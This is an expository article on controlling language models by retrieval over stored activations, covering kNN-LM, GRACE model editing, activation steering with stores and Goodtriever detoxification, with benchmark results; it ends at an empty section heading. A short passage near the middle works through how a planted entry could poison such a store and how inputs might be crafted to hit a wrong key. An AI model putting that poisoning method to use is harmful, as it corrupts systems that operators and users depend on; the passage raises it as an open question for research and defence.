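# Controlling language model behaviour by retrieval over stored activations

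## What is stored, how it is searched, and what it can change

Retrieval over stored activations is a method for controlling a language model while it runs. A system saves some of the model's internal states as the model processes example text, and labels each with information such as the word that came next. When the model later reaches a similar state on new text, the system finds the closest saved states and uses their labels to change what the model does. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Researchers have used the method to improve next-word prediction, correct a model's mistakes after release, carry skills from one task to another, and limit an intervention to the inputs that need it.

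### Activations and why similar inputs lie close together

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds to. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position. Llama 3.1 8B, a common test model in this research, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token prompt produces 320 activations even counting only each layer's output.

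Texts that call for the same continuation tend to produce similar activations, partly because of how a model predicts the next word. The model takes the dot product of its last activation with a learned vector for each word, then converts the scores into probabilities. If two prompts need nearly the same probabilities, nearly the same activation will work for both. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) give the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote". Someone who has no idea what Dickens wrote can still see that the same words could follow either phrase. They hypothesise that recognising such similarities is easier to learn than predicting the next word. If so, looking up similar examples could supply answers that the model's weights lack.

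Measurements inside large models support the idea, though the result depends on the layer. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, ran roughly 2,000 English sentences and a paraphrase of each through DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They checked whether sentences that were neighbours in one set had counterparts that were neighbours in the other. Their score is 1 when the nearest neighbours coincide and 0 when the two sets are unrelated. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers, where activations still reflect the wording, and high in the central layers. Randomly paired sentences scored 0 at every layer.

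Raw distances can also hide which sentences share a meaning. In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) compared sentences in five languages inside four models of roughly three to five billion parameters. Under plain cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), sentences with the same meaning overlapped with sentences about other things, because a few dominant directions mostly encode features such as the sentence's language. Godoy Ortiz then tested how often the matching sentence could be picked from 40 candidates in another language. Removing the dominant directions raised the success rate from 0.225 to 0.608 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 0.220 to 0.330 in Gemma 4 E4B at the same relative depth.

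### Writing, reading and weighting

A system can fill its store by running the model once over chosen text. At each point of interest, it saves an activation as the key and a value to use when that key matches later. The value may be the next word, a label such as "valid argument", or another vector. To read the store, the system uses the activation at the same layer and position in a new text as the query. It measures the distance from the query to the keys, keeps the k closest entries (the k nearest neighbours, or kNN) and combines their values.

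Engineers also use the terms key, value and query for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions in the same text. The store is separate from attention, and the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as explicit memory because it lies outside the model's ordinary computation and persists from one use to the next.

These systems descend from the continuous cache, introduced in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016). The cache relied on the fact that a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again. For example, "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers but 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. The cache was added to a recurrent network, the kind of language model that preceded transformers. It saved each recent activation with the word that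 followed, scored every saved entry by its dot product with the current activation, and mixed the resulting word probabilities with the network's own. The cache itself needed no training. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) extended it from a few thousand words to every activation seen so far, which required approximate search over millions of entries. Khandelwal and colleagues then built kNN-LM, which filled the store from a whole training corpus and attached it to a transformer.

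Their weighting rule makes nearer neighbours count for more. If dᵢ is the squared distance from the query to neighbour i, then

weight of neighbour i = exp(−dᵢ) ÷ [exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + … + exp(−dₖ)]

The store's probability for a word is the total weight of the neighbours that carry it. The system then mixes this with the model's own probability, using an interpolation weight λ between 0 and 1:

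p(word) = λ × p_store(word) + (1 − λ) × p_model(word)

Suppose that a query has three neighbours, two carrying word A and one carrying word B.

| Squared distance | Word | exp(−d) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.368 | 0.71 |
| 2 | B | 0.135 | 0.26 |
| 4 | A | 0.018 | 0.04 |

The store gives A a probability of 0.74. If the model alone gives A a probability of 0.20 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.74 + 0.75 × 0.20, or about 0.34. Words that are not stored with any of the neighbours lose a quarter of their probability.

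The scale of the distances matters a lot because the weights fall off exponentially. Some systems therefore divide each distance by a temperature τ before taking the exponential, as *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) does with kNN-LM. With τ = 10, the three weights in the example flatten to 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, and the store's probability for A drops to 0.66.

The weights depend only on differences between squared distances. Neighbours at squared distances of 101, 102 and 104 receive the same weights as those at 1, 2 and 4. A query that resembles nothing in the store can therefore produce the same confident answer as one that closely resembles an entry, unless a separate rule accounts for the absolute distance.

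### Four things a match can change

Mixing probabilities, as in the example, is the mildest intervention. It acts only on the output, and λ limits its effect. With λ = 0.25, nothing in the store can change any word's probability by more than 0.25.

A match can instead replace an activation inside the model. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes GRACE, a system that does this at a single chosen layer to correct a deployed model one mistake at a time. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model made the mistake. The value is a new vector, trained for 100 steps of gradient descent to make the model give the right answer. Each key also has a radius. When a later query falls within the radius of its nearest key, the saved vector replaces the layer's normal output; otherwise the layer works as before. Adding a correction can change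 older entries. If it falls near a key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the answers differ, GRACE sets both keys' radii to half the distance between them.

Adding to an activation is gentler than replacing it, because the original activation stays in the sum. A system can push a model towards a behaviour by adding a steering vector v to the residual stream, which changes h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v is usually the average difference between activations from examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not. With a store, the system can choose a different v for each input. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) describes a memory in which each key represents the situation in which a user said something, and each value is the change that the statement caused in the model's late layers. When a later conversation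 matches a key, the system adds that change back. *SteerCast* (2026) averages the steering vectors of the k nearest keys, in a model that forecasts time series, not text.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao et al., 2026) saves activations from an AI agent's successful and failed attempts at past tasks. For a new task, a text retriever finds similar past tasks by their descriptions, and the system computes a steering vector from the activations saved from those tasks. The system is a borderline member of this family because it searches text rather than activations.

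Finally, a match can control a gate, the rule that determines whether or how strongly to apply an intervention. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents K-CAST, a method meant to stop models from accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. K-CAST stores the activation of every labelled training argument. It finds the stored arguments nearest to a new one by cosine similarity, and the majority label among them, "valid" or "invalid", sets the sign of a fixed steering vector. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), the gate controls the strength of the steering. It scores how well the stored examples of desired and undesired behaviour surround the new prompt, compares that score with those of familiar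 prompts, and weakens or switches off the steering where the examples offer little support. This adds the check on absolute distance that the weighting formula lacks.

### How this differs from retrieved text and from a fitted classifier

The better-known form of retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, where the model processes them like any other text. Unlike retrieved activations, this text takes up room in the prompt and can be read by anyone.

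Jumle argues for a deeper difference between text and activations. When a fact is in the prompt, the model attends to it again at every new position and extracts whatever the current question requires. A stored shift is one fixed vector that averages the fact's effect at the time it was saved, so it omits anything that varies from question to question. On this account, activations should suit general tendencies better than particular facts. Zhao and colleagues argue that text is a poor carrier for skills, because an agent can have the right instructions in its prompt and still omit steps when it acts. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns facts and the other procedures.

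A learned gate compares the new activation with fitted parameters and keeps no examples. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that summarises a whole category of prompts, such as harmful requests, in a single condition vector. The method adds a refusal vector when the current activation aligns with the condition vector beyond a threshold. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) uses a linear classifier's score as the gate, scaling a single steering vector computed from the difference between two class averages.

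Valentino and colleagues object that such averaging loses information. For example, if the harmful prompts form two clusters on either side of the harmless ones, their average lies among the harmless prompts, while a nearest-neighbour search still finds both clusters. But averaging needs only one comparison per input, and a single mislabelled example among a thousand barely moves the mean. In a nearest-neighbour search with k = 1, that example decides the outcome for any query closest to it. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, grouping stored states into clusters and keeping the centre of each with a small set of steering vectors for that region.

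### Choices in building a store

The best activation to save depends on what it will be used for. The paraphrase results suggest using central layers to capture meaning, and *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that on nearly every text-embedding task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average. K-CAST works in the third quarter of the layers, where simple classifiers could best detect whether an argument was valid, while Jumle used three late layers because together they carried much more information than any one alone. The exact point within a layer also matters. Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, a score of prediction error for which lower is better, on held-out Wikipedia text. Without a store, perplexity was 17.96. Using keys from just before a normalisation step in the last layer reduced it to 17.06, and using keys from just after that step reduced it to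 16.06, so more than half of the gain depended on that choice.

Which tokens' activations are stored depends on what the system does. Next-word prediction needs an entry for every token, while judging whole prompts needs one vector per prompt, either from the last token (the only one that has all the others before it) or from an average over tokens. K-CAST uses the last token of the prompt, as does GRACE when it edits text generators. Jumle averages over the user's words. Acevedo and colleagues found that averaging brought paraphrases closer together than lining up the tokens in order did, presumably because averaging discards word order. The last token alone gave a similar but weaker signal.

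Systems also differ in how they compare a query with the stored keys. Khandelwal and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance, GRACE uses Euclidean distance, K-CAST uses cosine similarity, and the continuous cache used dot products. All of these measures give the same ranking when the keys have equal length. Lengths are fairly uniform, with a typical spread between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean in the four models that Dalili and colleagues examined. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026), an editor in the same line as GRACE, ignores length and matches by angle.

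Shared components cause more trouble than the choice of formula. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme case from Mamba, an alternative to the transformer: the accumulated internal states for ten sentences on topics from cats to quantum mechanics had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Whitening is the usual remedy. The system estimates the mean activation μ over many ordinary texts, finds the main directions U along which activations vary, and divides each coordinate by its typical spread:

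z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(h − μ)

Here Λ holds the variance along each direction. Suppose activations vary by about 10 units along a direction that encodes language and by 1 unit along one that encodes topic. A typical difference in language then adds 100 to the squared distance, while a typical difference in topic adds 1. After whitening, each adds 1. Jumle computed μ and the 256 leading directions from 100 generic prompts, and found that without whitening, the keys of unrelated situations were nearly as similar as those of related ones.

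Whitening can overcorrect. When Godoy Ortiz measured whitened distances, close translations were nearest to each other, but loose paraphrases were farther apart than sentences on different topics, because the rescaling magnified small differences in phrasing. A store that used whitened distance would find near-copies and miss paraphrases. Deleting only a few dominant directions, as in the cross-lingual test, avoids this. The number of directions to keep must also be chosen. In a test on choosing training data with Llama-2-7B, *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) obtained the best results with 768 of 4,096.

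The remaining settings control how much the store influences the output. GRACE uses only the nearest key, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues retrieve 1,024 neighbours for every word. They found that λ worked best at 0.25 when the store held the model's own training text and at 0.65 when it held text from a new domain. A gate also needs a threshold, which Jumle sets at the 95th percentile of the match scores on ordinary prompts, so that about one such prompt in twenty would pass.

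A large store forces a compromise between search speed and accuracy. An exact search compares the query with every key, so the computation grows with the number of entries times the length of the vectors. This is trivial for a few thousand labelled prompts, but the Wikipedia store has 103 million entries. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives its size as 200 gigabytes. Khandelwal and colleagues searched it approximately with FAISS, a software library that sorts the keys into clusters and searches only those nearest to the query. FAISS also compresses the keys, which distorts the distances. Recomputing the distances from the full keys improved perplexity from 16.65 to 16.12. With the keys on disk, the 2021 paper reports that this recomputation slows the model to under one token per second, compared with 277 using the approximate distances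 and 3,847 without a store.

### Claims and open questions

People who build these systems claim two advantages over changing a model's weights. They can inspect the entries, and they can add, correct or delete one without retraining the model. Khandelwal and colleagues adapted a single model to a new domain by giving it another store, and Hartvigsen and colleagues write that the influence of a new edit can be "controlled and monitored explicitly". However, while a value stored as a word is readable, one stored as 4,096 numbers means little to a person unless the system has also kept the text it came from. Adding an entry can also require training, as it does in GRACE, although deleting a GRACE entry does not.

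The same openness raises doubts that only experiments and proofs can settle. One is whether the nearest neighbours still help under distribution shift, when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those that filled its store and none of the neighbours is near. Dalili and colleagues report that several steering methods with no check for this made models more truthful on one test but worse at general knowledge and arithmetic.

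Poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of entries so that the system misbehaves. The worked example suggests that one bad entry can be enough for a given query. If someone plants an entry with word C at distance 0, it displaces the farthest of the three neighbours and takes 67% of the store's weight. With λ = 0.25, that adds at most 0.17 to the probability of C, but in a system that replaces activations and follows the single nearest key, the planted entry alone would determine the replacement.

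An adversarial neighbour is a wrong entry that is retrieved because someone crafted either the entry or the input to bring the two close together. An attacker with no access to the store can still craft the input. How much does an attacker have to change a prompt before its activation is close to the wrong key, and can a gate or a larger k prevent this?

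## Benchmarks of next-word lookup

Next-word prediction is the simplest test of a store of activations, because each stored value is a word and the test text contains the right answer. kNN-LM does well on this test but helps much less with text generation and question answering. Later studies give several reasons for the gap.

### kNN-LM and perplexity

Khandelwal and colleagues started with a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters, trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. After training, they ran the model once more over the same text and saved a key and a value for each token. The key is the vector of 1,024 numbers that enters the last layer's feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each position separately), and the value is the next word. They then used the interpolation formula for each prediction, with 1,024 neighbours and λ = 0.25.

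They measured the result as perplexity. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a system gives to the N words that actually occur in a held-out text, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A system that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. The store lowered perplexity on the test text from 18.65 to 16.12, which means the typical probability of the correct word (the geometric mean) rose from 5.4% to 6.2%. Adding a continuous cache of the recent text lowered perplexity further, to 15.79. On a corpus of books, a store lowered perplexity from 11.89 to 10.89.

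These stores contained only text that the model had already trained on. The gain was larger when Khandelwal and colleagues used a store with new text. A model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on about 3 billion tokens had a perplexity of 15.17. Adding a store made from the 3 billion tokens to the first model lowered its perplexity to 13.73, so looking the text up worked better than training on it. Perplexity was still falling when the store reached its full size.

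One example comes from an article about the first New Zealand rugby team to perform a haka. The test passage ends with "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The model alone gave that word a probability of 12%. The store gave it 99.8%, almost all of it from a single training passage about the "lasting impact" of the team's captain.

### Where the gain comes from

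Surprisingly, a model can benefit from looking up text it has already learned from. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) investigated this in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* by changing one component of kNN-LM at a time. Adding a store lowered the perplexity of their 268-million-parameter model from 21.75 to about 19.1.

The source of the keys mattered most. A transformer predicts the next word from the output of its last layer, while kNN-LM takes its keys from a point partway through that layer. The final mixture therefore combines predictions based on two different representations of the same context. When Xu and colleagues took the keys from the last layer's output and compared them by dot product, as the model does with its word vectors, perplexity fell only to 21.10.

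Surprisingly, approximate search gave better results than exact search. Perplexity was 19.17 with the approximate neighbours and distances from FAISS, and 19.74 with exact ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that a little imprecision stops the system from following its training text too literally. Khandelwal and colleagues, however, had improved their results by recomputing the distances exactly. Part of the discrepancy comes from the temperature. Once Xu and colleagues tuned it, exact distances helped with the full store, but exact neighbours still did slightly worse than approximate ones.

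The benefit also varies from word to word. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, sorted the words of a validation text by how closely the query matched its nearest key. The store helped most where the match was close, so they divided the queries into 32 groups by closeness and chose a separate λ for each. This lowered test perplexity from 16.12 to 15.50. The neighbours' weights discard information about absolute distance, and a λ that varies with closeness restores it.

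Many of the close matches on Wikipedia were near-copies. When Drozdov and colleagues rebuilt the store without any passage that shared eight or more consecutive words with the test text, about three quarters of the gain disappeared. Perplexity rose from 16.12 to 18.05, against 18.65 with no store. On PG-19, a collection of books, the same procedure removed only about 15% of the gain (perplexity was 50.95 without a store, 43.93 with the full one and 44.97 with the reduced one). There the store could still match a passage about a theatre "thronged from pit to gallery" with one about a storm of feeling that swept "from stall to gallery". Much of the improvement on the standard Wikipedia benchmark therefore comes from repetition between its training and test articles.

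### Rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues believed that the store was most useful for rare patterns such as names and facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* with GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They re-split the Wikipedia corpus so that the test portion contained more words that were rare in the store. kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original split and from 17.30 to 15.68 on the new one, less than half the improvement.

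They then grouped the test words by how often each appeared in the store and compared the average probabilities from the store and the model. The store matched or beat the model only in the groups of words with more than about 100,000 entries. For "FreeBSD", which had six entries, the store gave an average of 2.9% and the model 32.0%. The word "song" was an exception, since it had only 67,141 entries but the store gave it 52.5% and the model 42.1%.

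Retrieval was failing for rare words. When the correct word had fewer than ten entries, more than half the time none of the 1,024 neighbours was an entry for that word, so the store gave it a probability of zero. A rare word's keys were widely scattered, and the key nearest to one of them usually belonged to another word. Compression also distorted the keys of rare words more than those of common words. Nishida and colleagues tried other values of k and other temperatures, but the store's probabilities for rare words stayed below the model's.

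Distinguishing rare contexts from rare words makes these findings easier to reconcile with the earlier examples. In the rugby passage the context was unusual, but the answer, "development", was an ordinary word. The choice of average also matters, because Nishida and colleagues compared arithmetic means, whereas perplexity depends on logarithms and can improve greatly when a near-zero probability rises. A store could therefore lower the average probability of rare words and still improve their perplexity. When Drozdov and colleagues calculated perplexity by part of speech, every category improved, including proper nouns. Even so, the retrieval failures are a problem for anyone hoping to teach a model a new name by adding a handful of entries.

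### Better prediction without better writing

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether lower perplexity leads to better writing. Adding a store of 117 million entries lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model from 14.8 to 12.6. They then had the model continue the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages for 150 tokens, with and without the store.

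The automatic scores were mixed. MAUVE, which measures how closely a body of generated text resembles human text, rose from 0.773 to 0.793. But when GPT-3 scored the continuations, their perplexity worsened from 13.1 to 14.8, and a measure of how well each continuation fitted its opening did not change. Three professional English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the version without the store 51% of the time. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference, though probably not a large one. Automatic scores for a second system, TRIME, which trains the model and its retrieval together, did not improve either.

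The interpolation formula helps to explain this. With λ = 0.25, a correct word keeps at least 75% of its original probability, even if the store gives it a probability of zero. The store can therefore add at most 0.29 per word to the sum of negative logarithms from which perplexity is calculated, but it can subtract much more. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.001 and the store gives it 1, the mixture gives it about 0.25, which subtracts 5.52 from the sum. This outweighs the worst possible loss on 19 other words, so perplexity over a 20-word passage could fall even if 19 of the predictions became worse.

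Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The store raised the probability of the correct word for 42% of tokens and lowered it for 58%. Using a different model on the same corpus, He and colleagues found that the store's probability for the correct word was at least as high as the model's for 39% of tokens. When the system writes, it draws each word from the mixture, so slightly worse predictions at most positions can cancel out the benefit of getting a few more names right.

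Generation also changes the queries, because the system must search with activations from its own output, whereas every query in a perplexity test comes from human text. Wang and colleagues found that as the generated text grew longer, the store's predictions became more spread out relative to the model's and diverged further from them. They suggest that the model's writing drifts away from anything in the store, a form of distribution shift that makes the neighbours less relevant.

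### Classification and reasoning

*kNN-Prompt* (Shi, Michael and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 large on nine classification tasks, in which the model chose a word to complete a prompt, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review. Adding a store in the usual way raised average accuracy only from 56.2% to 56.6%. The label word was absent from the neighbours more than half the time, so the store often added no probability to any label.

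kNN-Prompt lets a group of related words stand for each label, so that "silly" also counts towards "terrible". It also corrects for label words that are likely regardless of the input. Accuracy rose to 69.6%, but the same two changes without a store reached 67.1%. The store therefore added 2.5 of the 13.4 points.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested larger models on harder questions. They attached two stores to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. One held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other 200 million tokens from about 3,900 mathematics textbooks. They chose k, λ and the temperature to minimise perplexity and used the same settings for every task. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B.

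| Test | No store | Wikipedia and news store | Mathematics store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 9.70 | 9.32 | 10.37 |
| Perplexity on mathematics textbooks (lower is better) | 5.36 | 6.03 | 5.22 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 23.64 | 24.00 | 23.04 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine two facts) | 25.14 | 24.48 | 24.63 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.88 | 43.94 | 43.26 |
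| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 45.72 | 44.28 | 45.63 |

Each store improved perplexity on its own subject and worsened it on the other. Most scores on the question-answering tests fell slightly. Some of Llama-2's scores fell further, such as GSM8K, which dropped from 14.83 to 12.05 with the Wikipedia and news store. Many of the other differences are under a point and could be noise. The results are stronger evidence that a store does not help with reasoning than that it does serious harm.

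Results on simpler tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, were somewhat better. Geng and colleagues report improvements on eight of nine datasets, but they had two stores and three models to choose from. One combination lost more than nine points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The poor results do not seem to come from the settings. Geng and colleagues searched for the λ that gave the best predictions of the answers to a few examples from HotpotQA and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The best value was close to zero, which means the system did best when it made almost no use of the store.

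To test what would happen if retrieval always succeeded, they also built stores that included the test questions themselves, so the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Llama-3's score rose from 55.8 to 95.6 on OpenBookQA, but only from 23.6 to 46.4 on Natural Questions and from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, the perplexity of the answers fell from 112.6 to 8.9, which shows that a system can assign much higher probability to the right answers than before and still get many of them wrong.

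Geng and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the lookup itself, which raises the probability of words that followed similar contexts but has no step for combining facts from different entries. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, one model correctly answered Tesco without retrieval. With retrieval it answered Asda, because the neighbours included a passage in which "Asda" followed the words "Supermarket giant". For a question about the total number of instruments in a list, the lookup retrieved sentences that ended in a number, but not the right one.

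The cap on the store's influence may explain some of the failures with perfect retrieval. Geng and colleagues considered values of λ up to 0.3 in their main experiments. At λ = 0.3, even if the store gives the correct word all of its probability, the combined prediction still favours a wrong word when the model gives that word more than about 43% and the correct word almost none. If the test with perfect retrieval used similar values, some errors to which the model gave high probability would have remained whatever the store contained.

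Stronger models may also benefit less from the store. Xu and colleagues found that it helped small models most. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the Wikipedia and news store lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.89 for Llama-2, but by 0.38 for Llama-3 and 0.43 for Mistral. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters.

### Goodtriever: avoiding toxic text with two stores

*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) uses next-word lookup to make language models less likely to produce insults, threats and hate speech. It has one store built from 264,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and another built from 1.16 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. The entries have the same form as in kNN-LM.

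For each word, the system searches both stores and combines three predictions:

p(word) ∝ p_model(word) × [p_nontoxic(word) ÷ p_toxic(word)]^α

The sign ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 2, the usual setting, a word that is twice as probable in the toxic store as in the non-toxic one has its score divided by four, and one that is ten times as probable has it divided by 100. In kNN-LM, λ limits how far the store can move any probability, but this formula has no such limit. Instead, before using the stores, Goodtriever usually keeps only the most probable words that together account for 90% of the model's prediction, so the stores can only reorder words that were already plausible.

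The weights within each store also need a high temperature to flatten them enough. Goodtriever retrieves 1,024 neighbours from each store and uses a default temperature of 100, while *From One to Many* (2024), which reuses the method, settled on 200.

Pozzobon and colleagues gave GPT-2 large 10,000 harmless openings and generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored every continuation from 0 to 1. They recorded the average of each opening's highest score and the share of openings with at least one continuation above 0.5. They measured fluency by the perplexity that a larger GPT-2 model assigned to the text. They mainly compared their method with DExperts, which gets its toxic and non-toxic predictions from two additional language models, each fine-tuned on one kind of text.

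| System | Average highest toxicity | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.39 | 25% | 24.66 | 0.0107 |
| Goodtriever | 0.22 | 4% | 27.11 | 0.0189 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 2% | 27.15 | 0.0334 |

Goodtriever came close to DExperts on toxicity and matched it on fluency. It took 43% less time than DExperts but 77% more than the model alone. Variety fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82 distinct word pairs per generated token. The method also worked on models from two other families with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It worked least well on OPT 1.3B, where the average highest toxicity fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

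The average highest toxicity remained at 0.22 when the stores were cut from 51 million tokens to about 1.5 million in total, still with human labels. It fell to 0.18 when Perspective API labelled the comments instead. That improvement is hard to interpret because Perspective API also scored the output, so its labels may simply have matched the scoring more closely than the human labels did.

Pozzobon and colleagues also tested whether the system could adapt as new kinds of toxicity appeared. They selected five groups of toxic comments, about politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians, with 1,284 to 2,389 comments in each. They added the groups to the toxic store one at a time and kept the non-toxic store fixed. For prompts, they used 200 toxic comments from each group.

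GPT-2 large alone had an average highest toxicity of 0.63. After all five additions, Goodtriever scored 0.40. A version of DExperts fine-tuned on each group in turn scored 0.46, because it lost some of what it had learned from earlier groups. Another version, retrained on all the accumulated comments at every step, did best, at 0.37. With Goodtriever, toxicity on a topic fell when comments on that topic entered the store, whereas retraining on one topic also changed the results on others.

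This is good evidence that operators can update such a system piece by piece, but weaker evidence about changes in language over time, because all five groups came from a single dataset and differed in topic, not date. Pozzobon and colleagues did not check whether the method made the model worse at discussing the groups of people that toxic comments often mention.

### The cost of lookup and ways to reduce it

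kNN-LM searches its store for every token, which made it about 14 times slower than the model alone in He and colleagues' test on Wikipedia. A store of 19 million entries from legal texts slowed another model by about 27 times, from roughly 28,000 tokens per second to 1,052. Goodtriever's 77% increase shows that the relative cost can be much lower with a larger model and different hardware.

Storage grows with both the number of entries and the length of the keys. Each key in Geng and colleagues' store of 610 million tokens has 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number the full keys would fill about 5 terabytes. The store they used took up 44 gigabytes, or about 72 bytes per entry, which requires heavy compression. Given Nishida and colleagues' results, this compression probably hurts performance most on rare words.

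He and colleagues saved time by searching less often. They trained a small network to predict λ from the context before each search, and skipped the search where the predicted value was lowest. Skipping half of the searches nearly doubled the speed to 530 tokens per second and raised perplexity from 16.65 to 16.67. They also removed redundant entries and shortened the keys from 1,024 numbers to 512. The shorter keys slightly improved perplexity, which Xu and colleagues take as another case where imprecision helps. Together, these measures made the system up to six times faster. On the Wikipedia test, even a sixfold increase would leave it at less than half the speed of the model alone.

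RetoMaton, which Drozdov and colleagues describe, links the stored entries in a graph. After a search, it can follow links from the neighbours it found instead of searching the whole store again for the next word.

### Replacing the store with trained weights

A more radical solution is to train a component that imitates the store and then discard the entries. Xu and colleagues tried this with a matrix containing one vector for each of the roughly 33,000 items in the model's vocabulary. They applied the matrix to the same activations that kNN-LM uses as queries, and trained it while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Mixing its predictions with the model's reduced perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35. They estimate that this preserved about 55% of the store's gain without any search, using about 34 million numbers instead of about 150 billion.

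The rest of the gain was harder to reproduce. Neither giving each word several vectors nor starting from the centres of clusters of stored keys brought consistent improvements, yet the full store kept improving as it grew. Khandelwal and colleagues had already tried a different substitute, a transformer trained until it predicted every word of its training text perfectly. Mixing its predictions with those of the original model lowered perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store, so memorising the text in the weights was evidently not enough to match the store. The store also benefits from activations that place similar contexts close together, and they conjecture that a model loses some of this when it memorises.

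A store is much easier to inspect than the trained components that replace it. In the rugby example, an operator could find the one passage behind the prediction and delete its entry. Xu and colleagues' matrix has a single vector for "development", shaped by every occurrence of the word in the training text, so it doesn't show which passage influenced a prediction, and removing one passage's influence would require further training. The same is true of DExperts, where the toxic comments affect predictions only through a model's weights. The network that He and colleagues use to skip searches avoids this problem by leaving the entries in place, but when it skips a search, there are no neighbours to inspect for that word.

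## Benchmarks of stored corrections

A store of activations can also correct a model's mistakes one at a time. Each match matters more here than in next-word lookup, because a correction system usually follows the single nearest entry, whereas kNN-LM averages over 1,024 neighbours, so one bad match rarely does much harm. A correction system also needs a rule for when the nearest entry applies. GRACE, the standard example, keeps thousands of corrections without disturbing the model's other answers, but later tests show that it usually fails to apply a correction when someone rewords the question.

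### How GRACE adds a correction

Each GRACE entry stores the activation behind a mistake as a key, along with a trained replacement and a radius that starts at a default value ε. For each new mistake, GRACE finds the closest existing key and measures the distance d to it. If d is greater than that key's radius plus ε, GRACE adds a separate entry. If d is within that limit and the existing entry already gives the right answer, GRACE widens the entry's radius by ε without adding a key. If d is within the limit but the answers conflict, GRACE adds a key and sets both radii to d ÷ 2.

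Suppose activations are points on a line and ε is 1. The model gets one singer's voice type wrong, so GRACE stores key A at position 0 with the answer "soprano". The entry covers everything from −1 to 1. The model then gets another singer wrong, whose activation is at 1.2 and whose voice type is "tenor". The distance of 1.2 is less than the sum of the two radii, 1 + 1, and the answers conflict, so GRACE adds key B at 1.2 and gives both keys a radius of 0.6.

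A rewording of the first question at −0.8 was inside A's radius before the change but is now outside it, so the model goes back to its original wrong answer. If someone reports that mistake too, GRACE widens A's radius to 1.6, because A is the nearest key, at a distance of 0.8, and its answer matches the new correction. A's region now includes key B, but inputs closer to B still get "tenor" because GRACE always uses the nearest key.

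For the same reason, shrinking the radii never changes which of two entries takes precedence. It only stops them from covering inputs farther away. This is cautious, since a conflict shows that nearby inputs can need different answers, but the entries cover fewer inputs as conflicts accumulate. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, report that the shrinking can make GRACE lose earlier corrections altogether.

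### Three measures of an edit

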